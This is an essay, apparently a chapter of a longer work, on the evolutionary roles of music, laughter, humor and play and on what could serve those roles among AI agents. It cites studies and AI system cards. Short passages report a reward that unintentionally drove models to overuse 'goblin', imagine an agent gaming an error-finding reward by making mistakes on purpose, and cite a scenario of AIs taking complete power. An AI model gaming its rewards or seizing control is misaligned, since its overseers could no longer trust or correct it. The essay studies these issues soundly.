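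### Grooming a hundred friends

Savage, Loui and colleagues (2021) argue in *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding* that music allowed early humans to form bonds in larger groups than other primates can. Monkeys and apes bond largely by grooming, one partner at a time, while a hundred people can sing together in one evening. If each partner needed 15 minutes of grooming a day, an animal would need nearly five hours to groom everyone in a group of 20, and nearly 25 hours in a group of 100.

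A steady beat, a small set of pitches and a lot of repetition make it easy to predict what other singers will do next and to join in. These features are much less useful to someone singing alone. Savage and colleagues propose that people first invented simple forms of music, which helped them make allies. Selection then favored people who enjoyed music and were good at it, much as dairy farming favored adults who could digest milk.

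The Aché case fits well with the idea that music began as an invention, but the kind of music they kept does not fit the idea that music bonds groups. They kept solitary singing, which does little to bond a group, and lost dancing, which should do a lot, yet their communities continued. A few hundred people who know one another may not need music to bond, so the Aché are a weak test of a theory about larger groups.

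The more basic objection from Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues is that bonding through music invites cheating. Suppose singing together makes each member of a group give up 1 unit of benefit to provide the others with 3 in total. If everyone responds to the music, each gains 2. A mutant who sings along but feels no urge to help gains 3. Its descendants should spread until nobody helps, unless people can recognize non-helpers and stop helping them. Savage and colleagues reply that individuals who form more and better bonds benefit personally, but this depends on their partners returning the help.

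The critics also think language coordinates people with less effort than music does, since the person directing a rowing crew shouts "row!" rather than singing. Savage and colleagues answer that people find it hard to keep up a conversation with a large group for hours, whereas all-night music and dancing is common around the world. The two sides disagree partly because the critics have in mind tasks like getting rowers to pull at the same moment, while Savage and colleagues have in mind tasks like making wedding guests feel like one family.

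### Moving in time

Researchers have tested the bonding theory by randomly assigning some people to sing, dance or move in time together and others to do something else, then measuring how the participants treat one another. Savage and colleagues cite several such experiments, including work by Wiltermuth and Heath (2009), in which people who had moved in time cooperated more in games played for money. In one study, singers in a choir of more than 80 people reported a larger increase in closeness than singers in smaller choirs.

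Two meta-analyses support the general effect, but they don't settle whether music or a steady beat adds anything beyond other kinds of coordinated movement. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly. Atwood, Mehr and Schachner raised this problem in 2020, and their criticism comes from both sides of the debate, since Mehr belongs to the signaling team and Schachner to the bonding team. Savage and colleagues respond that an effect remained in a virtual-reality experiment designed to rule out such explanations.

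Even a real effect on generosity might not be the one that mattered in evolution. *The origins and function of musical performance*, a review by a supporter of the bonding theory, concludes that making music together creates a feeling of belonging, which leads to cooperation only after repeated meetings have turned it into personal relationships. If so, a single session followed by a money game tests the wrong thing. A better experiment would follow groups for months and record who helped whom when helping required a sacrifice.

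### Wolves, war dances and lullabies

Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues think music shows other people that a group already cooperates. When several wolves howl at once, a listener can tell that the pack has at least that many members. A war dance can also show how well a group cooperates, because dancers who stay in time through a difficult routine have probably practiced together and can probably fight together. The display may make rivals retreat and impress potential allies.

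The best comparative evidence comes from birds. In a study of nearly 10,000 species, calling together was associated more than twice as strongly with defending a territory as with having stable social bonds. Direct tests in humans are much smaller. *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts* examined the idea in five hunter-gatherer women in the Republic of Congo, according to *The adaptive role of musicality in human evolution*.

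The signaling theory explains lullabies separately. A human baby is helpless for a long time and may have to compete with siblings for care. A parent who sings to it is awake, nearby and not talking to anyone else, so the song is fairly reliable evidence of attention. Tickling and making faces also require a parent's attention, so the Aché may have stopped singing to babies but still shown them attention in these other ways. That possibility makes it harder to explain why selection would have produced an adaptation for singing in particular.

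The bonding and signaling theories overlap so much that almost any social use of music fits one or both. Fritz (2021), a neuroscientist, warns that the bonding theory is too broad to test or disprove easily. Savage and colleagues suggest testing whether moving in time together does more to make people feel closer or to make them look like a strong team. A larger effect on closeness would favor bonding over signaling.

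### What would bind AI agents

Savage and colleagues compare a group's songs to passwords, because someone who knows the songs has probably lived among the people who sing them. AI agents can use real passwords, or digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. An outsider can learn a song by listening, but can't work out a well-made key from signed messages. Agents can also act at the same moment without a drumbeat by sharing a clock and a protocol, which is a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages.

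Trust is a harder question because it depends on whether the agents share interests. Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues expect signals to become as efficient as possible when sender and receiver have the same interests, as cells in one body do. A thousand copies of one model working on one task for one owner come close to this, so we should expect them to exchange short messages rather than perform for one another. But copies with identical weights (trained parameters) can still have different interests, for example when one represents the buyer of a house and another represents the seller.

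Agents with different owners could rely on contracts. If an agent would gain 10 by breaking an agreement and has a 50 percent chance of being caught, a deposit of more than 20 makes cheating unprofitable. This requires no ritual, but the contract has to define a breach and somebody has to detect it. People rely on friends partly for help that no contract covers. Agents doing open-ended work together might need something similar, such as a trained disposition to help reliable partners. That disposition could serve the same purpose as friendship without songs or ceremonies.

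Agents might also inspect one another's code, which people can't do with one another's brains. A short program that always repays a loan is easy to check, but a neural network is harder because an observer can't tell from its billions of parameters what it will do in a new situation. The inspector must also confirm that the code it read is the code that is running.

Current language models are poor at choosing partners even when they have evidence. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, agents often settled too soon on the worse of two peers, which may look a little like loyalty. A record of each peer's results and a rule for trying both would have helped them choose, but a shared song wouldn't have.

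Groups of agents can acquire common practices without ceremonies. The agents in Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques's paper did so by copying one another's instructions. An Aché dance can be lost when the last person who knows it dies. Written instructions are much easier to preserve, because a company can restore a text file even after every agent that used it has stopped running.

Agents that work with people are a different case, because people have human brains. A robot that looks after infants might do well to sing to them, even if it never sings to other robots.

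### Two ways for art to disappear

The theories differ on when art would disappear. If art is a by-product of other faculties, music would last as long as minds found patterns in sound rewarding, even among agents with perfect contracts, unless selection could remove music without changing those faculties. Music would disappear if engineers redesigned the faculties, for example by building an agent that analyzed sound without being drawn to any of it.

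If art exists to bond groups, whether agents keep it depends on what else could secure their cooperation. They could keep every faculty that music uses and still give up music once signatures and deposits secured cooperation with less time and energy. Researchers could test this by letting groups of agents develop a shared ritual, then giving some groups a reliable way to enforce agreements and changing how agents in other groups process patterns. Under the bonding theory, the ritual should fade in the groups that can enforce agreements, while under the by-product theory it should fade in the groups whose pattern processing was changed.

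People have had written contracts, courts and police for a long time, yet they still sing at weddings, and Italians sang together from their balconies during the coronavirus lockdown. Music may have survived because contracts don't replace the bonds it creates, or because human hearing and pleasure have hardly changed. It is hard to separate these explanations using human history.

The Aché fit neither prediction. Nothing suggests that their musical faculties had changed, and hardship seems to have ended their dancing, rather than an easier way to bond. Practices that have to be taught can also disappear because people stop teaching them. Language models can similarly have an ability they don't use. A model that learned to write verse from human text can keep the ability through later training but never use it, if nothing in its work prompts it to and it is penalized for every extra token.

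## Ape laughter, machine jokes and the purpose of humor

Laughter, unlike the lullaby, doesn't have to be taught. Babies born deaf laugh, and so do young apes when tickled. Marina Davila-Ross of the University of Portsmouth used these sounds to estimate how old laughter is. According to National Geographic's *Scientists tickle apes to reveal evolutionary origins of human laughter*, she recorded three human babies, seven orangutans, five gorillas, five bonobos, four chimpanzees and a siamang (a large gibbon) while people tickled their palms, feet, necks or armpits.

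Two researchers compared the recordings on 11 measures of pitch and timing. Davila-Ross and her colleagues then looked for the family tree that explained the similarities with the fewest evolutionary changes. That tree matched the one geneticists had already worked out. Human laughs were most like those of bonobos and chimpanzees, less like those of gorillas and least like those of orangutans. Five species have 105 possible family trees, so the match is unlikely to be luck. *Reconstructing the evolution of laughter in great apes and humans* (2009) concludes that all five species inherited laughter in response to tickling from a common ancestor that lived 10 to 16 million years ago.

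Closely related species also have similar lungs and throats, so some of their other calls might produce the same tree. The case for laughter is stronger because all the species laugh in the same situations and with the same open-mouthed expression. However, the sounds differ a lot. A chimpanzee laughs while breathing both in and out and sounds like a handsaw cutting wood, but people laugh only as they breathe out.

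*Rhythm and timing in laughter* (De Gregorio, Davila-Ross and Lameira, 2026) analyzed 140 bouts of laughter from 17 apes and children. Tickling produced evenly spaced sounds, like a steady "ha-ha-ha". Only the children changed tempo with the situation, laughing faster when tickled than when playing. But most of the ape tickling recordings came from the 2009 study, so this isn't independent confirmation, and the human sample was only 13 bouts from four children.

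### How a laugh keeps a fight playful

A playful bite can look like an attack. Davila-Ross and Palagi (2022), in *Laughter, play faces and mimicry in animals*, argue that animals use laughter and the open-mouthed "play face" to show a playmate that the attack isn't serious. The face may have begun as the first movement of a playful bite, and the laugh as the heavy breathing of wrestling animals. If animals that gaped and panted got into fewer real fights, selection could have exaggerated both into signals. Davila-Ross and Palagi found similar muscle movements in the play faces of six carnivores, including meerkats and lions, though they studied those two only in online videos.

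In several species, play lasts longer when the animals return each other's play faces. The exchange may prolong the game, or animals that are already enjoying themselves may both play longer and return more play faces. Experiments with recorded calls are a better test because the researchers control which animals hear them. Keas that heard other keas' play calls stopped what they were doing and began to play. Recordings of chimpanzee laughter had no comparable effect on chimpanzees. The best experimental evidence that play signals encourage play therefore comes from a parrot, whose play calls evolved separately from ape laughter.

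The evidence on human bonding has a similar gap. *Robert Provine*, an article about the laughter researcher, cites a finding that listeners can judge how close two people are from the sound of their laughter. Laughter evidently reveals closeness, but the finding doesn't show that laughter creates it.

The ancestry of laughter also doesn't reveal the origin of humor, because the ape recordings trace the kind of laughter that tickling causes. Apes laugh mainly when they play or someone tickles them, whereas people also laugh at jokes, out of politeness and at other people's misfortunes. Kamiloğlu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Tickling induces a unique type of spontaneous laughter*, collected 887 spontaneous laughs from everyday situations. Both software and human listeners could distinguish the laughs of tickled people from laughs at jokes, funny sights or mishaps.

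One incident hints that something like amusement may be older than humans. Pia, a young chimpanzee at a safari park, pulled her father's hair to get him to play, but he didn't budge. She went away, lay down for a while and suddenly began making play faces by herself. Davila-Ross and Palagi compare this to human laughter at a harmless surprise but describe such incidents as rare.

### Two fish in a tank

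Researchers often explain humor as incongruity followed by resolution. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) describes a version in which a joke violates an expectation and the listener then finds a new interpretation that makes sense. This account does not explain why people enjoy jokes.

In *Inside Jokes* (2011), Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams suggest that mirth is the pleasure with which the brain rewards the discovery of a mistaken assumption. People have to think quickly, so they make many assumptions without noticing. A wrong one can spoil later reasoning, but looking for it takes effort and seldom brings an immediate benefit. On their account, mirth provides the incentive to look.

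An old joke shows the steps. Two fish are in a tank. One asks the other, "Do you know how to drive this thing?"

1. The word "fish" makes the listener think of an aquarium.
2. The listener doesn't consider any other kind of tank and treats the aquarium as a fact.
3. The word "drive" conflicts with that picture.
4. The listener traces the conflict to the assumption about the tank and replaces the aquarium with an army vehicle.
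5. The mistake has done no harm, so nothing spoils the pleasure of finding it.

If the joke began "Two fish are in an army tank", it would contain the same facts but wouldn't be funny, because the listener would never mistakenly assume a fish tank. A comedian sets up errors for an audience to discover. Jokes would then be a by-product of a reward that evolved for checking one's own thinking.

The theory is hard to test because almost any joke involves some mistaken expectation. One indirect test is to check whether funny people are good at catching their own errors. Greengross, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *Heritability of Humor Production Ability*, asked 1,363 British twins to write cartoon captions and answer three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball.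 Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Scores on the questions barely correlated with how funny the captions were. This counts only slightly against the theory, since three questions are a crude measure and the theory concerns enjoying jokes, not writing them.

### Harmless violations

The psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed in 2010 that people laugh when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time. In one of their experiments, people read about a church that raffled off a large SUV. Churchgoers were less likely than others to find this funny, presumably because they cared more about the norm the church had broken.

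This account explains tickling well, since tickling is a mock attack by someone the victim trusts. It also connects humor to play fighting, where a laugh marks an attack as harmless. It explains the fish joke less well, because the fish don't obviously break a norm. Supporters can answer that a pun breaks a norm of language, but if every surprise breaks some norm, the theory rules out very little.

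### Funny students and funny twins

Humor might instead work like the bowerbird's bower, as a display that is hard to produce without the quality it advertises. *Humor ability reveals intelligence, predicts mating success, and is higher in males* (Greengross and Miller, 2011) tested this with 400 students at the University of New Mexico, who had ten minutes to write captions for three New Yorker cartoons. Six judges who knew nothing about the writers rated the captions and found most of them not funny at all.

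Greengross and Miller found that funnier students tended to be more intelligent. Humor had a correlation of 0.38 with vocabulary and 0.25 with abstract reasoning. Its correlation with mating success, measured mostly by numbers of partners and casual encounters, was only 0.13 for men and 0.14 for women, and neither figure was statistically significant. When they analyzed both sexes together, humor did predict mating success, but it explained only about 3 percent of the variation. They conclude that humor evolved at least partly through sexual selection, but so small an effect is weak support for that conclusion.

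The men's captions were also modestly funnier on average. A randomly chosen man would beat a randomly chosen woman about 61 percent of the time. PsyPost's *Meta-analysis of 28 studies* reports the same tendency across other research. In *Do women seek humorousness in men because it signals intelligence?*, Weisfeld, Nowak and colleagues found that husbands made their wives laugh more than the reverse in the United States, Britain, China and Turkey, but not in Russia. Greengross and Miller expected men to be funnier because women choose partners partly for their humor. But societies may also encourage men to joke more, and none of these comparisons separates the two explanations.

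The twin study, a more direct test, included 448 pairs of identical twins and 196 pairs of fraternal twins. Identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins in how funny their captions were, so the study found no sign of a genetic influence. In the best-fitting model, upbringing and other experiences accounted for all the differences.

That result counts against the idea that jokes advertise good genes, because they can do so only if funnier people differ genetically from others. It is compatible with the error-finding theory, since selection could have given everyone much the same capacity for mirth. But Greengross and colleagues calculate that their study had only a 27 percent chance of detecting a genetic effect of the size they estimated. Their twins had a median age of 66, about nine in ten were women, and each wrote only two captions. Humor could also advertise something other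 than genes, such as the qualities of a good parent.

### What could do each job in a machine

A program can correct the mistake about the fish without being amused. Suppose it gives the aquarium a probability of 98 percent and the army vehicle 2 percent. It expects a question about driving one time in ten in an army vehicle, but only one time in 10,000 in an aquarium. After reading the question, it should give the army vehicle a probability of:

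(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.95

Pretraining also penalizes a language model for such errors.

The weakness of this comparison is that the program had already listed the army vehicle as a possibility. If the program had initially given it a probability of zero, no evidence could have raised that probability. A consistency check can also compare only the statements a system has written down, while the mistakes that matter in *Inside Jokes* are assumptions people don't notice they are making. Checking every pair of statements is also slow, since 1,000 statements form almost 500,000 pairs. An agent that had to reason quickly might therefore benefit from a reward for finding its own errors.

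Such a reward would resemble the bonus for learning progress that Schmidhuber proposed for curious agents, and he has explained jokes in much the same way. An agent could easily abuse the reward by making mistakes on purpose and then discovering them.

Replacing the play signal is easier. An agent hired to test another agent's defenses could first send a digitally signed message identifying the attack as a drill and specifying its target and end time. That is far more precise than a laugh. But a human laugh provides some evidence of the laugher's mood, because listeners can tell spontaneous laughter from deliberate laughter, while a signature doesn't prove what the sender intends. Explicit messages should therefore work well between agents with the same owner and less well between strangers.

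Testing people directly is the most convincing substitute for humor, at least if humor advertises intelligence. In Greengross and Miller's study, vocabulary accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation in humor, so a short test is a much better guide to someone's vocabulary than a joke is. Testing is a less convincing substitute if jokes mainly reveal something harder to test, such as goodwill or an understanding of the audience.

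### Captions and cards

Hessel and colleagues turned the New Yorker's caption contest into a benchmark in which a model matches captions to cartoons, picks the funnier of two captions or explains a joke. In an example from *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), the model has to choose which of two captions won for a cartoon of a man handing a woman a hot dog outside a pyramid with a food vendor on top. One caption jokes that the grill marks could pass for hieroglyphs. The other is "Of course it's kosher -- who do you think built this place?"

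Early language models ranked captions much worse than people did. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues reported that a small amount of training on human preferences brought models to expert level at ranking. Machine-written captions have improved too. Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Wings of Imagination*, had one language model look for clashing ideas in a cartoon, a second build chains of associations from them and a third write the caption. This worked better than other ways of prompting. *Not Human, Funnier* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which human and machine-written jokes were about equally funny in several formats.

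A model that ranks captions well may not share people's taste in other kinds of humor. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on records of an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a deliberately offensive party game. In each round, a person saw a prompt and picked the funniest of ten cards to complete it. The models chose from the same ten cards in 4,947 rounds. They judged each round twice, with the cards in a different order the second time.

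| Comparison | Same card chosen |
|---|---|
| Random choice and a person | 10% |
| A language model and a person | 13–18% |
| The most popular card and a person | 19% |
| Two different language models | 21–45% |
| The same model, with the cards reordered | 50–63% |

All five models did worse than a rule that always picked the card most popular with players. They agreed with one another more than with people. Language models might share a sense of humor, but some of the agreement had simpler causes. Grok 4 favored the last card in the list, and DeepSeek-V3.2 favored the third. Fettach and colleagues could predict more than a third of the choices made by these two models and Gemini 3 Flash from the cards' topics and positions, without looking at the prompt.

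The records don't show how often two people would choose the same card, so the models' low scores may partly reflect how much people disagree. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and all agreed on only 32 percent of them. If they had to pick one joke from each pair, random choices would have produced full agreement on 25 percent. An AI judge matched the human consensus on 58 percent of the pairs, which isn't clearly better than guessing given how few pairs there were.

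*HumorRank* (2026) ranks nine models by the jokes they write, with other models as judges. If models prefer the same jokes for reasons that people don't share, developers could see a model rise in such a ranking and count it as progress even though people find it no funnier.

### Where the goblins came from

Training a model to be playful can have odd results. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures so often. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175 percent and the use of "gremlin" rose 52 percent. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

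One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses: (66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78.

The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76 percent of the datasets that the company checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures rose almost as fast, in relative terms, when it wasn't. Some of the model's own answers were then used for further training, which strengthened the habit. The model also mentioned raccoons,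 trolls, ogres and pigeons more often, while most of its mentions of frogs turned out to be relevant.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress it.

The model's use of the word "goblin" was a by-product of selection for playfulness. It resembles the runaway flourish that could develop if each language model graded the next, except that here the model's habit changed while the reward stayed the same. It also shows how easily humor can miss its purpose under optimization. OpenAI wanted a playful style, and training reinforced a word that raised the score. Mentioning a little goblin could be charming once, but the reward could not account for whether the audience had already heard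 the joke.

### Making jokes and finding them funny

OpenAI's explanation doesn't require the model to have found goblins funny, because a reward for creature metaphors is enough to produce them whether or not anything in the model corresponds to amusement. Producing humor and enjoying it are largely separate even in people, since Greengross and colleagues note that those who write the best jokes aren't necessarily those who laugh the most. A high score on a caption test therefore shows that a model can predict what people will find funny, but it is little evidence of whether the model finds anything funny.

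If Hurley, Dennett and Adams are right, finding something funny involves an internal reward for discovering one's own hidden mistakes. Researchers could test whether an agent has anything like this reward by hiding false assumptions in several tasks, where finding them wouldn't improve its score. An agent with such a reward should still prefer the tasks that let it find them, though this preference wouldn't show whether it felt any pleasure.

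AIs could keep making jokes just because customers enjoy them, but they are less likely to keep a sense of amusement. In their essay on *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humor's role in human prehistory seems "rife with contingencies". They argue that, as with curiosity, other methods could serve the same purpose more efficiently. They don't expect a sense of humor to survive if AIs with very different goals take complete power, and they consider that a tragedy.

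Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that scientists still debate what humor is for, which makes it hard to know how much its role depended on our particular evolutionary history. If humor evolved to impress mates or to keep wrestling apes from hurting each other, they are probably right, because most AI agents have neither need. If it evolved to catch unnoticed mistakes, any agent that reasons quickly from incomplete information will share that need. Such an agent might meet it without mirth, but would have more reason to develop some counterpart to humor. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI might have a distant analogue of humor that made no sense to people.

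Their argument applies most clearly to an AI that starts with no trace of the human trait. Today's language models learn from human writing, including jokes, and may have picked up some of our taste in jokes as well as how to write them. If they have, their choices in the card game suggest their taste is already only loosely related to ours.

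## AI models without a task and whether they play

It is hard to tell whether a machine finds anything funny, but play is easier to look for because Burghardt's criteria mostly concern behavior. *Do bumble bees play?* (Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues, 2022) applied these criteria to bumblebees. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had noticed that bees that learned to roll balls for a reward also rolled balls that earned them nothing.

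The researchers connected a nest to a box in which a clear path led to unlimited sugar water and pollen. Nine loose wooden balls lay on one side of the path, and nine balls fixed to the floor lay on the other. The 45 bees had access for three hours a day over 18 days, and they rolled balls 910 times, with the most active bee accounting for 117 of those. Before their first roll, the bees entered the two areas about equally often. Afterward, they entered the area with loose balls 1,467 times and the one with fixed balls 952 times.

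The researchers spent much of the study ruling out useful purposes for the rolling. A bee looking for food extends its tongue or bites, and no bee did either to a ball. Bees clearing away clutter would have kept the path free, but these bees rolled balls in various directions, including toward the path. Males rolled balls 330 times, but all 16 mating attempts the researchers saw were with female bees. Young bees rolled the most. In a second experiment, bees that were at most three days old at the start averaged 11 rolls, while bees at least ten days old averaged 4.

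To test whether rolling was rewarding, the researchers let 42 other bees walk through a yellow chamber and a blue one in turn, only one of which contained balls. Each bee then chose between the two chambers, both now empty. The odds of a bee choosing a color were about five times higher if that chamber had contained balls, though with so few bees the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 24. The bees may have liked a chamber with objects in it rather than the rolling itself, but their preference for loose balls over fixed ones makes that less likely.

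A preference doesn't show that a bee feels pleasure. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* describes related experiments in which bees responded more favorably to an ambiguous signal after an unexpected treat, much as a person in a good mood might. Some researchers attribute this to motivation rather than emotion.

### Two copies of Claude

Unlike a bee, a language model can describe what it feels, but it learned to do so from people's descriptions of their own feelings, so its behavior may be better evidence than its words.

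In tests reported in its May 2025 system card for the language model Claude Opus 4, the AI company Anthropic had two copies of the model talk to each other, giving them prompts such as "You have complete freedom" and "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". In at least 90 percent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They also commonly discussed how AIs communicate and made up stories together.

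Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times per conversation on average, and "dance" appeared in 99 percent. By the end, most had turned to cosmic unity and effusive thanks, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or nearly blank messages. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

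In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish about these conversations, the interviewer describes the two copies as converging in "some sort of feedback loop". A small tendency can grow large in such a loop. If each reply were 10 percent more rapturous than the last, the rapture would about double in 7 turns but grow seventeenfold in 30. This fits another of Anthropic's results, in which copies that could end the conversation at any time stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they hadn't reached the emoji or the silence.

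### Eighteen agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave single agents more time and a memory. The system prompt included "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each agent could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. After each response, the software started the agent again with its own last message as input, for ten cycles. Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

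| Model | Carried out a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophized about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent treated its freedom as an assignment. It outlined how ants find routes and invented an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a repellent scent. It then wrote a program to test the algorithm and found four bugs in the code, although it couldn't run it. A Gemini agent predicted its first action in the next cycle, got it wrong and redesigned the experiment. An Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running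 after its session.

The models may be less consistent than they appear in the table. Szeider set the randomness of their output very low, so repeated runs of one model were likely to resemble each other. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, which made some kind of inquiry the obvious response.

*It started with a wrong answer*, from a small informal project called AI Ludens, describes a survival game in which 12 agents started with 100 units of energy and could trade, talk, move or rest for up to 50 turns. In the first run, in February 2026, all 12 agents died. They had been told in their instructions that they needed to trade, but they kept talking until the end.

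The same page describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where posts deal with consciousness, existence and tips for automating work. The themes resemble those of the laboratory conversations. But people set up these agents and can tell them what to post, so the posts are weak evidence of what agents do without a task.

### Which tasks models choose

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks, told it to complete whichever it preferred, and rated each task by how often the model chose it. Some options were open invitations, such as "Do anything you like", and others let the model opt out, such as "Do nothing". The model chose open invitations more often than ordinary assignments. Its highest-rated tasks included designing a whimsical deep-sea creature and writing a monologue for a time traveler.

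Claude Opus 4 also had a weak preference for easy tasks, and a task that lets the model do anything it likes is among the easiest, so these choices may not reflect playfulness. Its strongest preference was against harmful tasks, 87 percent of which it rated lower than doing nothing. Developers train models to refuse such requests, so the test evidently picks up habits from training.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a more careful test of which tasks a model prefers. The company wrote groups of tasks that differed in only one respect, such as difficulty. The model favored tasks that required invention over those that required reproducing existing knowledge, and the more invention a task required, the more the model favored it. It also favored tasks that let it decide what the result would be. It slightly preferred harder tasks, so a preference for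 easy work can't explain these choices.

In a separate tournament among 3,640 realistic tasks, Mythos 5.1's favorites were questions about AI alignment and introspection, mathematical problems with a deadline, and urgent creative or personal requests. Several earlier Claude models had favored inventing languages, but Mythos 5.1 did not. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the newer model's welfare assessment "contained few surprises".

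### Burghardt's criteria applied to machines

Burghardt's first criterion for play is that the behavior is not fully functional where it occurs. The conversations between copies of Claude meet it, since nobody scored them or used what they produced. AlphaZero's self-play games don't meet it, because the program was built to win and every move was part of an attempt to do so.

Burghardt's third criterion is that play differs in form from the serious version of the behavior. Claude's exchanges of emoji and silence look nothing like its ordinary answers. They could be an exaggerated form of its usual politeness, but Burghardt counts exaggeration as a difference in form. The o3 agent's project doesn't meet the criterion because it looked just like assigned work, with plans and debugging. AlphaZero partly meets it because it moved faster and more randomly in training than in matches.

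The fourth criterion is that play must be repeated but not rigid. The bees' rolls lasted from 0.4 to 31 seconds and followed different tracks. The late stages of the Claude conversations were much more uniform, and 2,725 spirals resemble a caged animal's pacing more than a bee rolling a ball. Szeider's agents fit this criterion better, because even those that followed the same pattern pursued different subjects.

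The fifth criterion, that play begins when an animal is well fed and unstressed, is hard to apply to a language model, which never goes hungry. The survival game gave its agents an artificial version of hunger. *Play vs Delusion*, also from AI Ludens, considers whether they valued conversation more than survival or failed to use what they knew about trading. Hungry meerkats play less, so agents that talk until they die don't closely resemble animals at play. But the agents' energy was only a number in their instructions, and they may have ignored it by mistake rather than by choice.

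Claude also drifted into spiritual language within 50 turns in about 13 percent of Anthropic's automated safety tests, which gave the model a specific task or role. Animals usually stop playing when something more urgent comes up. Because an assigned task sometimes failed to interrupt Claude's drift, it looks more like a feedback loop than play.

### Reward and outside demand

The second criterion, that play is voluntary or rewarding in itself, is the hardest to check. AlphaZero fails it because it was rewarded only for the results of its games. The curious agent that kept jumping over a skull in Montezuma's Revenge comes closer to meeting it, because its exploration bonus rewarded the jumping itself. The fact that a designer chose that bonus does not necessarily disqualify the agent, since bees' attraction to rolling balls also came from outside them, through natural selection.

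A language model receives no reward of this kind while it talks to a copy of itself, because its training has ended. "Rewarding" would have to mean that the model reliably seeks out the activity, ideally even when it has to give something up. Models' reports about themselves are little help. Szeider had the six models continue from each agent's history and rate how much experience the agent had, from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). GPT-5 rated the Gemini histories 1.0 on average, while Gemini rated the same histories 8.3.

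Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them. Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the same doubt about itself in 94 percent of its interview responses, noting that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic doesn't think this reflects advanced self-awareness and suggests that the model may have been trained on discussions of the problem.

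Choices are better evidence than self-reports, but they can be unstable too. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* found that two models rated tasks differently when they answered freely than when they answered in a fixed format. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model (2025)* combines verbal and behavioral tests, and some of its experiments are based on trade-offs, in which the subject must give up one thing to get another.

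Researchers could adapt the bees' colored chambers by letting an agent learn that a command called "blue" opened a set of puzzles and "yellow" opened an empty room, with no text describing either as fun. Later, the agent would have to give up points on an assigned task to use either command. If it kept giving up points for the puzzles across different wordings, and stopped when the puzzles were gone, that would be good evidence that the puzzles were rewarding in the behavioral sense.

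Freedom from outside demand is hard to achieve for a different reason. A language model produces text whenever software calls it, and even a prompt that offers complete freedom asks for a response. Szeider's agents couldn't decline to start another cycle, whereas a bee could ignore the balls and take the clear path to the food.

The best evidence on this point comes from the conversations that the copies of Claude could end. They left after about seven turns, which makes the opening discussion look more voluntary than the later rapture. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the copies may have been following the human pattern of ending a conversation after an exchange of thanks. A clearer test would let an agent stay silent without penalty from the beginning and count how often it started anything.

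### Bernard Suits and unnecessary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits proposed a different test in his 1978 book *The Grasshopper*. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole fastest by carrying it there and dropping it in. The rules forbid this, and the golfer accepts them because they make golf possible. Suits called this acceptance the "lusory attitude", from the Latin word for play.

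The two tests can give different results. Rolling a ball has no goal and no rules, so the bees play by Burghardt's criteria but don't play a game in Suits's sense. A professional golfer who no longer enjoys golf may fail Burghardt's second criterion, but she still plays a game in Suits's sense because a salary doesn't stop her from accepting the rules.

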